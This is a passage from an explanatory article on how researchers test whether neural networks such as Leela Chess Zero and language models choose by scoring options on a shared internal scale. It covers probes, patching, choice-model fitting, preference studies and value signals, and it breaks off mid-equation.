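# How to tell whether a neural network scores its options on a shared scale

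## What an internal evaluation function is, and what can look like one

A neural network often has to pick one option from several. A chess network picks a legal move, and a language model told to do only one of two tasks picks which one to do. Nobody programs these choices directly. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the network until its outputs are good enough, and researchers then have to investigate how the finished network chooses.

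A neural network may choose by scoring every option on one scale and taking the option with the highest score. The computation that produces the scores is called an evaluation function, a term from game-playing programs, where it meant a routine, usually hand-written, that turned a position into a number. The network may instead react to each kind of option through a separate rule, with no common score between the rules. Both designs can produce the same choices over a wide range of cases, so telling them apart takes experiments on the network's internals as well as its behaviour. Neuroeconomists, who study how brains make choices, have disputed for two decades whether people and monkeys use a shared scale, which they call a common currency.

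### The claim in three parts

A network has an evaluation function for some set of options if all of the following hold:

1. Each option gets a score, meaning a number inside the network that stands for how good the option is.
2. The scores share a scale. Equal scores mean equal worth, whatever kind of option they belong to.
3. The choice depends on the scores. If one option's score rises and nothing else changes, the network becomes more likely to pick that option.

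With s(a) for the score of option a, the simplest form of the claim is

P(a over b) = F(s(a) − s(b)),

where F is some rising function that turns a difference in score into a probability. The kind of option appears nowhere on the right-hand side, and that absence is what "shared scale" means. A chess network with one scale for captures and another for defensive moves would have scores, but the equation would give no answer when it had to choose between a capture and a defence.

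Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, requires an evaluation function to score options on a single continuous dimension that records how much better one option is than another, so an ordering alone is not enough. The account leaves open where the score comes from. The score may be the sum of values given to separate attributes, and the value of a good may level off as the amount grows. An evaluation function can therefore include rules of thumb. A chess program that adds points for pieces and subtracts points for an exposed king has an evaluation function, even though each term is a crude heuristic, because it combines the terms into one number before choosing a move.

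Economists use "utility" for something weaker. If a person's choices satisfy a few consistency conditions, such as transitivity (whoever picks a over b and b over c also picks a over c), economists can derive a utility function that the choices maximise. Vlaev (2018) points out in *Local Choices* that the theory does not assume the person explicitly represents this function. Sripada likewise distinguishes axiomatic value, which describes a pattern of choices, from mechanistic value, a represented quantity that causes them. An evaluation function, as we use the term here, is a mechanism, so consistent choices do not establish that a network has one.

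### Why the question arises

Much of the interest in internal evaluation functions in AI systems goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. A learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, is a network that has come to work this way through training. The definition is about a system's internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because it runs no search and its designer did the optimizing.

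"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) distinguishes the objective an observer would infer from a system's behaviour from the objective the system's own search uses. An observer could infer the first kind for any object, even a brick. The difference matters when circumstances change. In the paper's example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. An agent whose internal objective is "reach a door" and one whose objective is "reach something red" behave identically until the doors are blue. Finding the agent's internal score and what it measures would allow us to predict what it will do then. An evaluation function is only part of the paper's definition of an optimizer, which also requires search. A network could score a handful of options in one pass without searching.

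Another reason, unrelated to optimization, concerns the welfare of AI systems. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) think that whether language models have evaluative representations bears on that welfare. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* looks for these representations, which capture how favourable something is to a model rather than what the thing is like. For example, calling an ice cream good is an evaluation, while calling it cold is a description.

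### Terms for a network's workings

A network processes its input in successive layers, and the numbers these layers produce for a particular input are called activations. Most of the networks in recent work are transformers, the design behind language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer's residual stream as a running sum that every layer reads from and adds its result to. A score that one layer writes there is available to all later layers, so the residual stream is an obvious place to look for one. But it also holds much other information, and in large models it has up to tens of thousands of dimensions.

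A policy gives each available action a probability. For instance, the chess engine Leela Chess Zero contains a policy network that takes a single board position and returns a probability for every legal move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied this network without the search program that normally uses it.

Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, supplies two exact notions of value. Both rest on the return, the sum of all rewards from now on with later ones discounted:

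G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, where a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025) explains that an agent that knows the best achievable Q can act optimally by taking the action with the highest value.

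Q gives each option its own number, while V gives one number to the whole situation, so a V-type signal is not by itself a score for options. Researchers have found both types in language models. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes neurons that encode the expected value of the current state, and *The Value Axis* (2026) describes a direction that indicates whether a model is on the right track. *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026) instead reads out the relative value of alternative next tokens.

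Researchers have four main tools for finding such signals and testing what they do.

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, trained to predict a quantity from a network's activations. Gilg and colleagues had language models choose between pairs of tasks, used the choices to fit a utility for each task, and trained a probe of the form w·x + b to predict the utility from the activations x. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) warns that probes detect correlations. A probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, so its result is a hypothesis that needs a further test.

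Steering is one such test. The researcher adds a chosen direction to the activations, often the direction w from a probe, and observes how behaviour changes.

Patching replaces activations from one run with those from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which a language model first processes "The Louvre is in" and the researcher saves its activations. The model then processes "The Colosseum is in" while the researcher overwrites the activations at one place with the saved ones. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that place carries information about the landmark. Copying activations from a run that shows a behaviour into a run without it tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether they are necessary to maintain it. Neither result implies the other.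 For example, if two components can each produce the behaviour alone, disrupting one of them leaves the behaviour intact.

Ablation removes an activation or sets it to zero. It is less precise than patching because it deletes everything the activation carried, relevant or not, but a narrow ablation can still be informative. In Leela, about 1.5 million numbers govern how information flows between squares. Jenner and colleagues set just one of them to zero, and in more than a tenth of their chess puzzles this was enough to cut the probability of the correct move from, say, 50% to 18%.

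### What can pass for an evaluation function

Separate heuristics are the most familiar alternative to an evaluation function. A chess network might play a knight fork, an attack on two pieces at once, because of the geometry of the position, without estimating how good the result would be. Psychologists have described similar shortcuts in people. Hayden (2025), in *Compare first, evaluate later*, gives the example of choosing an apartment. Under the lexicographic heuristic, a person takes the apartment that is best on the most important attribute, perhaps location. Under elimination by aspects, the person sets a threshold on one attribute, discards every apartment below it, and moves on to the next attribute. Neither procedure computes an overall value, yet Hayden notes that heuristics can produce choices almost indistinguishable from optimal ones except in rare edge cases. An experiment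 that samples ordinary choices will mostly miss those cases.

A network may also map situations to actions directly. Sripada lists condition-action rules, which trigger a fixed action in a certain situation, and habits, which repeat actions in proportion to how often the agent has performed them before. The case closest to current AI is policy gradient methods, a family of training procedures that raise the probability of actions that were followed by high reward and lower the probability of the others. The neuroscientists Hayden and Niv, whose argument Sripada reports and disputes, hold that the resulting tendencies are not values. For example, the best policy in rock-paper-scissors plays each move a third of the time, and this probability specifies how often to play a move rather than estimating how good the move is.

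In a lopsided version of the game, a win with rock scores 2 points, any other win scores 1, and the loser loses the same number of points. The best policy plays paper half the time, and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against an opponent who does the same, all three moves have an expected return of zero, so the policy's preference for paper doesn't reflect a higher action value.

This matters because every policy network ends in one number per action, from which it computes the probabilities. If "good" meant "likely to get picked", those numbers would count as scores, and every such network would have an evaluation function. Claiming that a network has one is informative only if the score stands for something other than the pick itself. Sripada replies to Hayden and Niv that reward still serves as a common currency in policy gradient methods, because it ranks different settings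 of the policy during learning. That is correct, but it concerns training, and a quantity that guided training need not exist in the finished network.

The remaining rival is pairwise comparison without standing scores, in which the network compares two options and produces a result for that pair only. Vlaev describes a theory of this type, decision by sampling, in which the chosen option is the one that wins the most better-or-worse comparisons on single attributes. Some comparison procedures lead to circular choices, while others can't be distinguished from an evaluator by behaviour. Suppose options x and y each have two attributes. A network that compares attribute by attribute and adds the differences computes (x₁ − y₁) + (x₂ − y₂). A network that scores each option first and then subtracts computes (x₁ + x₂) − (y₁ + y₂). The results are always equal, but only the second network computes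 a score for x alone.

A common argument that networks score their options is that they could not plausibly store a verdict on every pair. The 6,000 tasks that Gilg and colleagues used, for example, make about 18 million pairs. The argument rules out a lookup table, but not a network that works out each comparison afresh from the options' attributes. A score that is present when an option appears by itself would be better evidence, and Gilg and colleagues did take the activations for their probe from prompts with a single task.

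### A four-option example

Suppose two networks choose between pairs of options, which come in two kinds, A and B. Options A1, A2, B1 and B2 are worth 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5. The evaluator network holds these four values and picks the option with the higher value. The rule network picks any A over any B, and if both options are the same kind, it picks the one worth more. This rule is a lexicographic heuristic with kind as the most important attribute. Both networks rank the options in the order A1, A2, B1, B2, so they make the same choice on all six pairs.

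If B1's worth rises by 1.0, to 2.0, the evaluator network moves B1 above A2 and level with A1, while the rule network still picks A2 over B1. Most other changes would not distinguish the two networks, because their rankings diverge only when an option's worth moves past that of an option of the other kind. If B1 rises by only 0.4, it stays below A2 in both networks, and if B2 rises by 0.6, both networks move it above B1.

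A probe can be misleading here even when it fits perfectly. Suppose the rule network stores two unrelated numbers for each option: a label, which is 1 for A and 0 for B, and a size within the kind, which is 1.0 for A1 and B1 and 0.5 for A2 and B2. A linear probe that adds label and size returns 2.0 for A1, 1.5 for A2, 1.0 for B1 and 0.5 for B2. These are the options' exact worths, but the network never adds the two numbers. If B1's worth rises by 1.0, its size becomes 2.0 and the probe returns 2.0, but the network still picks A2, which is worth 1.5.

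Training the probe on one kind of option and testing it on the other exposes the problem. The label is the same for every A option, so a probe trained on A learns "size plus 1.0". For B1 and B2 in their original state, it returns 2.0 and 1.5 instead of 1.0 and 0.5. Both scores are 1.0 too high, but their order is correct, so a researcher who checked only the correlation within B would see a perfect result.

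Steering can mislead as well. The direction of the probe that fitted all four options includes the label, so a large enough push along it makes the rule network treat B1 as an A. B1 then beats A2, as it would in the evaluator network. An edit can also change a choice without acting on a score. In *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), a language model picks a number between 1 and 30. Raising a single activation changed its answer from 17 to 15, and neither answer is better.

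The table sets out what each account predicts. "Transfer" refers to a probe trained on A options and applied to B options.

| How the network chooses | Choices | Probes | Transfer | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation function | Fit one scale; B1 passes A2 once its worth exceeds 1.5 | Find a score for each option, even when it appears alone | Correct order within B and correct level against A | Raising B1's score makes it beat every option whose score it now exceeds |
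| Separate heuristics | Can fit one scale until worth changes across kinds; B1 stays below A2 | Can recover every option's worth by adding unrelated signals | Often correct order within B, wrong level against A | Changing B1's size reorders only the B options; changing its label can move it past an A |
| Direct mapping from situation to action | Follow the training cases; no fixed prediction when B1's worth changes | Find the likely action, and perhaps a worth that plays no part in the choice | No reason to expect it, unless the A and B situations resemble each other | Edits change particular responses and need not carry over to other pairs |
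| Pairwise comparison without standing scores | Can match the evaluator exactly, or run in circles | Find a difference when both options are present, and no overall score for one alone | Possible for differences on attributes that A and B share | Edits change the result for one pair and need not help the option against other rivals |

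## Testing whether choices fit a single scale

The easiest tests to run use only a network's choices, not its activations. If a network scores its options on a shared scale, its choices between different pairs must be consistent with each other in certain ways, which researchers can check. Psychologists and economists developed most of these tests for people. Researchers now also use them on language models, which can answer thousands of questions without tiring.

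### The procedure

1. Choose options of at least two kinds, and pair them both within and across kinds.
2. Show each pair in both orders and in several wordings, and record how often the network picks each option.
3. Count preference cycles, such as a over b, b over c and c over a.
4. Fit a utility to each option, using only some of the pairs.
5. Predict the choices in the remaining pairs from the utilities, and compare the predicted probabilities with the observed ones.

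Utilities are comparable only between options linked by a chain of choices, so the tested pairs have to connect all the options. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had language models choose which of two questions to answer, from 200 questions in ten categories. The first question in each category was paired only with the first questions of the other categories, the second only with the second, and so on. This produced 20 separate groups of ten questions. The choices determine the utilities within each group, but not how one group's utilities compare with another's. The models also never chose between two questions from the same category.

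The order of the options matters because many language models favour the first or the second position. If a network always picks the first option and the researcher always shows the options in the order of some list, the network's choices form a perfect ranking that matches the list. If the researcher instead randomizes the order for each pair and shows each pair once, the same network's choices are random. Showing each pair in both orders exposes the bias in either case.

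Cycle counts also need a baseline. Three options make three pairs, and the choices within those pairs can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles. A network that chooses by coin flip therefore produces a cycle in 25% of triads on average.

### Two models for fitting a scale

The Bradley–Terry model gives every option i a utility u_i and sets

P(i over j) = σ(u_i − u_j), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

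The probability P of choosing i over j is 50% when u_i − u_j is 0, 73% when it is 1, and 95% when it is 3. The model is easiest to test in log-odds, the logarithm of P/(1 − P), because the log-odds of i over j equal u_i − u_j. The log-odds of i over k therefore equal the log-odds of i over j plus the log-odds of j over k, a property called additivity. To account for position bias, a researcher can add a constant to the difference in favour of whichever option comes first, as Wang and colleagues did.

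The Thurstone model treats each utility as variable. Every time the network chooses, option i's utility is a fresh draw from a bell curve with mean μ_i and variance s_i², and the option with the higher draw wins. This gives

P(i over j) = Φ((μ_i − μ_j) / √(s_i² + s_j²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If all options have the same variance, the Thurstone model behaves much like Bradley–Terry. If each option has its own, the model can fit many more patterns of choice.

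### Why transitivity is weak evidence

Suppose the evaluator network from the four-option example follows the Bradley–Terry model, with the options' worths as utilities. The log-odds are 0.5 for A1 over A2 and 0.5 for A2 over B1, so the network makes each of these choices 62% of the time. The log-odds for A1 over B1 are their sum, 1.0, so it chooses A1 over B1 73% of the time.

If the rule network follows its ranking 95% of the time, its log-odds of picking the higher-ranked option are 2.94 for every pair. Its majority choices are transitive, but its log-odds are not additive. If they were, the log-odds for A1 over B1 would be the sum of 2.94 for A1 over A2 and 2.94 for A2 over B1, and the network would pick A1 over B1 99.7% of the time instead of 95%.

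Counting cycles can favour the wrong network. If the researcher asks about each pair once, the evaluator's choices among A1, A2 and B1 form a cycle 21% of the time, almost as often as coin flips would, compared with 5% for the rule network. The evaluator does worse because its scores are close together and its choices are noisy. Incoherent choices therefore do not rule out an internal score. Repeating each question and taking the majority answer removes the cycles from both networks, so counting cycles no longer distinguishes them.

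Accuracy on held-out pairs has a similar weakness if it only measures whether the fit predicts the right winner. The rule network picks the higher-ranked option 95% of the time in all six pairs. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal amounts of data on each pair instead predicts about 85% to 88% for neighbours in the ranking, 98% for options two places apart and 99.7% for A1 over B2. Its accuracy is still perfect, because it predicts the right winner in every pair.

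A Thurstone model with free variances can closely fit choices that violate additivity. If each option's standard deviation is ten times that of the next option down, the model can give the higher option a 95% to 97% chance of being chosen in every pair. A good fit is therefore evidence of additivity only if the fitted variances are reasonably similar.

The additivity test has limits too. An evaluator whose scores are far apart, and which answers wrongly 5% of the time for some unrelated reason, also picks the higher-scoring option 95% of the time on every pair, so it fails the test. The test needs options close enough in value that the network doesn't pick the same one nearly every time. A network that only adds up the differences between options on each attribute passes exactly, so even a perfect fit does not prove that the network scores its options.

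### Changing the menu

A network with standing scores should treat any two options the same way whatever else is on the menu. When the Bradley–Terry model is extended to longer menus, each option's probability is proportional to e^u, so adding an option doesn't change the odds between the others. The evaluator network's odds for A1 against A2 are 1.65 to 1 when it sees only those two. When B1 is added, it picks A1 50.6% of the time, A2 30.7% and B1 18.6%, and the odds for A1 against A2 are still 1.65 to 1. Under the Thurstone model these odds can change, but a new option can never raise the probability of one that was already there.

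This test can detect decision by sampling, in which an evaluator scores each option by counting its single-attribute wins against the rest of the menu. Suppose option x has attributes 3 and 1, and option y has 1 and 3, so each wins once. If the researcher adds option z, with attributes 2 and 0, x beats z on both attributes and y beats it on only one, so x leads y by three wins to two. An evaluator that adds the attributes would give x and y a score of 4 each, with or without z.

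An additivity or menu test on a language model has to compare answers from separate prompts. If one prompt labels three options A, B and C, the model's probabilities for the three letters come from a single calculation, and log-odds taken from one set of probabilities always add up, whether or not the model scores the options on a shared scale.

### Consistency checks on a chess engine

In an early application to a strong AI system, *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested whether Leela Chess Zero gives equivalent positions equal scores. Leela rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Nobody knows the correct rating of a difficult position, but the rules of chess imply that some positions must have the same rating.

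One check swapped White's and Black's pieces, which does not change the prospects of the player whose turn it is. Another played a forced move (the only legal one), which cannot change the result. A third played the move Leela recommended, since a position should be worth as much as its best move, apart from a small change as the game gets shorter. The last rotated or reflected boards without pawns and recorded the largest gap across seven such changes.

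| Change to the position | Positions | Gap above 0.05 | Gap above 0.25 | Gap above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two sides' pieces | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Play the forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Play the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Rotate or reflect the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |

Large failures were rare, but in one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move that allowed White to force checkmate. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%.

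These rates describe Leela's network and its search program together. By default, each rating came from a search of 400 nodes, in which the program explored possible continuations and combined the network's judgements of them. With 3,200 nodes, the number of failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Since search removes inconsistencies, the network alone is probably less consistent than the two together, though the experiment did not test it separately. The checks also covered only ratings of positions, and a network could rate positions consistently but choose moves in some other way.

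### Utility Engineering

The best-known result on language models comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which tested 23 models. The options were 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Each prompt described two options and told the model to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers showed the model each selected pair in both orders, and in most experiments they sampled ten answers to each prompt. They fitted a Thurstone model to the answers, with a separate mean and variance for each option's utility. Since 500 options make 124,750 pairs, they started with a random selection of pairs and then concentrated on those whose options had similar fitted utilities and few comparisons so far.

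More capable models, as measured by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, made more coherent choices. As scores rose, models chose more decisively, the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately, and the share of triads that formed a cycle dropped, to below 1% in the largest models. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities also changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the question, relabelled the options or placed the question after long passages of software code.

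The results are good evidence that one ranking describes most of the models' choices across different kinds of outcome, but weaker evidence for a scale. Mazeika and colleagues converted the choice probabilities into winners and losers before calculating accuracy, and the model they fitted had free variances, so a network like the toy rule network would also have scored well. The trend in cycles could arise without a change in how the models choose. If the rule network's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, its cycle rate also falls from 5% to 1%. The cycle rate depends on the options too. Cycles occur mostly among outcomes with nearly equal utility, and three outcomes drawn at random from such a varied list will usually be far apart.

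Two of their other experiments test more than a ranking. In one, the models compared lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. In standard expected utility theory, a lottery's utility is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, so this test depends on the distances between utilities as well as their order. The gap between a lottery's fitted utility and that average was smaller in more capable models. The other experiment was close to a menu test. The researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting in a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, and otherwise named one that their own pairwise choices had ranked lower.

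### Position bias and neutral answers

Averaging over the two orders improved the fit across a wide range of models, and Mazeika and colleagues illustrate why with GPT-4o. When offered $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It took the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both when the sum was $1,000. The researchers interpret "always pick A" as a strategy that models learn for expressing indifference. The answers also fit a simpler explanation, that being listed first adds a fixed bonus to an option's score, which decides the answer only when the two options are nearly equal. In either case, a strong order effect is compatible with an underlying score.

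The bonus can be very large. Wang and colleagues estimated it for 20 models, which had to perform whichever task they chose. On a set of work tasks, Llama 3.3 70B's odds of picking the first of two equally attractive options were 257 to 1. Models that reason before answering generally had smaller biases. On the questions, more capable models produced fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycle rate, so the finding in *Utility Engineering* holds for newer models and for choices with consequences. But without the models that had strong position biases, the correlation weakened to −0.60 on the questions, and on the work tasks it was only −0.25, which can't be distinguished from zero with 13 models. Part of the trend therefore comes from more capable models having less position bias.

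A forced choice can also produce a ranking that disappears when the model is allowed to give a neutral answer. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) had GPT-4o compare lives in the same 11 countries using two rating scales. The model ranked some countries above others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale that included one.

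Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers are largely products of the question format. A shared scale could still produce both results if the countries' scores differ slightly and the model gives the neutral answer when differences are small. Alternatively, offering the neutral answer may trigger a separate rule that all lives count equally. Their experiment can't distinguish these explanations. It also doesn't directly test the ten-to-one figure, because they averaged ratings, while Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves to choices between different numbers of lives. Keeping the neutral answer and raising the number of lives on one side would help tell the explanations apart. If GPT-4o has a shared scale with the reported exchange rates, then weighing ten lives in one country against one in another should make it stop giving the neutral answer for some pairs of countries but not others.

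Another of their experiments tested whether ratings of single options agree with direct comparisons. Five language models judged pairs of cover letters that differed in cultural style, such as individualist or collectivist. The models rated each letter separately in one condition and stated a preference between the two in the other. If both tasks use the same score, the difference between the separate ratings should match the stated preference. The results differed significantly for three of the six cultural dimensions, though only modestly, by at most 0.17 on a scale from −1 to 1. Asking for reasons before the rating had a larger effect, up to 0.77.

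Extracting the answer differently does not solve the problem. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked language models survey questions about values and read the answers in three ways: from the probability of the option's label, from the probability of the full answer, and from freely generated text. With all three methods, the answers varied considerably with prompt style and with the order and labels of the options.

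### What averaging can hide

Averaging over orders and wordings removes some of this variation but may misrepresent individual choices. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations were of seven kinds, including physical harm, disloyalty and unfairness. They built six sets of examples of decreasing severity and presented each in two orders, which gave 60 sets of 21 choices across the five models. They read each choice probability directly from the model's output instead of estimating it from repeated answers.

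In 36 of the 60 sets, the majority choices fitted a single ranking. Only 8 sets did so with every majority at 90% or more. Reversing the order in which the violations appeared changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm worst of the seven violations, but second from last when the order was reversed. When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, and these rankings were nearly identical. For three of the four, the average ranking didn't match the ranking from any individual set.

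Wasson and colleagues call the average ranking an artifact, and it may be, but averaging 12 noisy readings of a real score would also give a ranking that no single reading shows. Human raters had judged the examples of physical harm more severe than those of disloyalty in every set, and all four average rankings put physical harm first and disloyalty last, so the averages probably contain some real information about severity. The 36 successes are also stronger evidence than they look, since coin flips would produce a full ranking of seven options only about once in 400 sets. The order reversals are the more damaging finding, because in many individual choices an option's position mattered more than its content.

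The 90% threshold is stricter but no better at detecting a scale. The toy rule network passes it on every pair, while the toy evaluator fails because its choice probabilities range from 62% to 82%. Wasson and colleagues also tested whether the choices could come from a mixture of several rankings, and 13 of the 60 sets passed. Both toy networks would pass too. Wasson and colleagues themselves describe transitivity as necessary but not sufficient for weighing one moral value against another.

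### Changing an option's worth

In the four-option example, the two toy networks began to behave differently when B1's worth rose above A2's. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran a similar test on language models in *Incoherent Values?*. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and used a model to write seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They then compared every version with 30 fixed statements about other matters, 20 times each. If a network scores an outcome, improving that outcome should not make the network pick it less often over the same statement.

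Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of these seven-point curves never dipped. Yet the configurations tested on direct comparisons between two versions of the same outcome picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. Separate heuristics would produce this combination of reliable ordering within a kind of outcome and unreliable comparisons across kinds.

A noisy evaluator would also produce this result, and other results in the study favour some common signal. A single small dip fails a curve, but the closest curve without dips explained 93% of the variation on average. A statistical model that used the version's place in the order scored 91.8% on a measure of how well it predicted held-out choices, compared with 66.4% when the versions were shuffled. The test can also be too lenient. A flat curve never dips, so a network that always picked any A over any B would pass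 every time. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, 80.1% with reasoning on, but its average curve was nearly flat. A convincing result would need curves that rise and cross 50% where the two options are equal in worth.

On this measure, coherence did not clearly improve with size. Without reasoning, the pass rate was 25.3% for GPT-5.4 Nano, 54.1% for the larger Mini and 41.3% for the full GPT-5.4. Reasoning before answering raised these rates to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6% respectively. In some models from other developers, reasoning made less difference or lowered the rate.

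### Whether the utilities matter outside the test

A utility that fits a model's choices may not influence anything else the model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the fitting procedure on seven models, and the utilities predicted which option the model chose in 94.4% of held-out choices on average. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks framed as a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

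Other models judged the results without knowing which outcome was at stake. They preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The tasks left room for improvement, because an explicit instruction to make an effort produced the better entry 76.8% of the time. The sponsor did affect the work in one case. When a win would fund something harmful, judges preferred the sponsored work to work done with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time.

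The models might still compute scores for outcomes when a prompt asks them to choose, but have no mechanism that links those scores to the quality of an essay. Such scores would explain the choices in the experiment but would poorly predict the models' behaviour in other settings.

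## Working out whether a signal scores the situation, each action or the choice already made

Researchers cannot show from choices alone that a network scores its options, so they also look for value signals in its activations. A signal that is high when things are going well for the network and low when they are going badly may be a state value (how good the situation is), an action value (how good one action is) or a chosen value (how good the action already chosen is). These often rise and fall together. Action values can decide the choice directly. A state value can help only if the network also works out where each option leads, and a chosen value comes too late to affect the choice.

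### What each kind of value implies

A single state value cannot rank options. To choose by state values, a chess program has to evaluate the position that follows each legal move and pick the move whose resulting position is worst for the opponent, who plays next. This is a search one move deep. The program normally makes each move on a board and runs the network again on the resulting position. A network that chose this way within one forward pass (a single run from input to output) would have to represent the positions that follow at least the serious candidate moves, with a value for each. Finding those positions and values within the pass would be strong evidence of internal search.

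The values by themselves would not be enough. In chess no reward arrives until the game ends, so a move is worth exactly as much as the position it leads to. If values are expected scores for the player to move, with 1 for a win and ½ for a draw, then

Q(s,a) = 1 − V(s′),

where s′ is the position after move a. A probe that recovers this number could be reading the value of a successor that the network has represented, or an action value that it computed without representing any successor. A researcher who wants to show search also has to find the successor itself, for example information about a threat that exists only after the move, and to show that editing this information changes the move's value. Jenner and colleagues reported signs of look-ahead in Leela, and Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, recovered the same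 phenomenon in a case study, with a more complete chain of computation. But representing a future move is less than evaluating the position that results from it.

The action value Q(s,a) is defined in terms of the future, but a network can learn to estimate it directly from a position and a move, without simulating what follows.

A chosen value depends on the choice, so it can appear only after the network has selected an option, in a later layer or at a later token. It is useful, for instance, for comparing an outcome with what the network predicted. Neuroeconomists make the same distinction when they separate offer-value neurons from chosen-value neurons in monkeys. If an agent always picks the best option, the chosen value equals the state value, because both equal the highest action value. They differ only if the agent sometimes picks a worse option.

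### Changing the option that the network rejects

The most informative test is to change the worth of the unchosen option while keeping everything else fixed. In the four-option example, when the evaluator network chooses between A1, worth 2.0, and B1, worth 1.0, it picks A1 73% of the time. The researcher raises B1's worth to 1.5, still below A1's, and compares the signal before and after the change, using only trials in which the network picks A1.

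| Signal | B1 worth 1.0 | B1 worth 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Action value of A1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Action value of B1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Chosen value, when the network picks A1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| State value (expected worth of the choice) | 1.73 | 1.81 |
| Probability of A1 | 73% | 62% |

Only B1's action value rises by the full 0.5. The state value rises a little because the network sometimes picks B1. It would not change if the network always picked the better option. The probability of picking A1 falls even though A1 is worth as much as before. So if a supposed score for A1 falls when B1 improves, it is a relative quantity, such as a probability or a difference, and does not measure A1's value alone.

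This change leaves A1's action value and the chosen value both at 2.0, so it does not separate them. The researcher can separate them using trials in which the network picks B1, because the chosen value is then B1's worth while A1's action value is still 2.0. With a language model, the researcher can also write the answer into the model's output and read the activations at the next token. The chosen value should change with the written answer, but the action values should not. Timing also helps, because if a probe can read the choice from layer 20 but the value only from layer 25, the value probably did not cause the choice.

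A state value should persist even when only one action is available. For example, it should still separate winning chess positions from losing ones when there is only one legal move. It should also stay the same whichever move the researcher asks about.

Lin and colleagues found signals of this kind in Leela. They decomposed the network's computations into sparse features, components that are active on only a few inputs and often match a recognisable chess concept. One feature is active on every square of the board in positions that Leela rates above 0.8 on its scale from −1 to 1, and another does the same in positions it rates below −0.8. Like the direction described in *The Value Axis*, these features describe the whole situation, so they cannot rank moves. Leela's value head needs this information whether or not the choice of move depends on it.

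Other features in Leela are specific to a move. Lin and colleagues removed features one at a time, measured the effect on the probability of each of Leela's top two moves, and kept the 100 most influential features for each. The two sets overlapped by 7% on average, or about 13 shared features. The overlap was 1.6% in positions where Leela strongly preferred one move, and 13.7% where both moves started from the same square. Leela therefore seems to assess different moves largely separately. Both action values and separate heuristics would produce this pattern, so the overlap doesn't show whether the assessments share a scale.

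The unchosen-option test is harder to run in chess than in the toy example, because repositioning any piece can change the value of every move. A researcher could instead use a strong chess engine to find pairs of positions in which the best moves are equally good but the second-best moves are not.

### Why any softmax output can be described as a set of values

The numbers from which a policy network computes its probabilities are called logits. The softmax function converts the logits z as follows:

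π(a|s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b).

Logits look like scores, and a result from reinforcement learning makes it tempting to treat them as action values. The result concerns entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives a bonus for keeping its choices random. The bonus is the entropy of its policy, −Σ π log π, multiplied by a temperature τ. The agent therefore picks the probabilities that maximise

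Σ_a π(a|s) [Q(s,a) − τ log π(a|s)],

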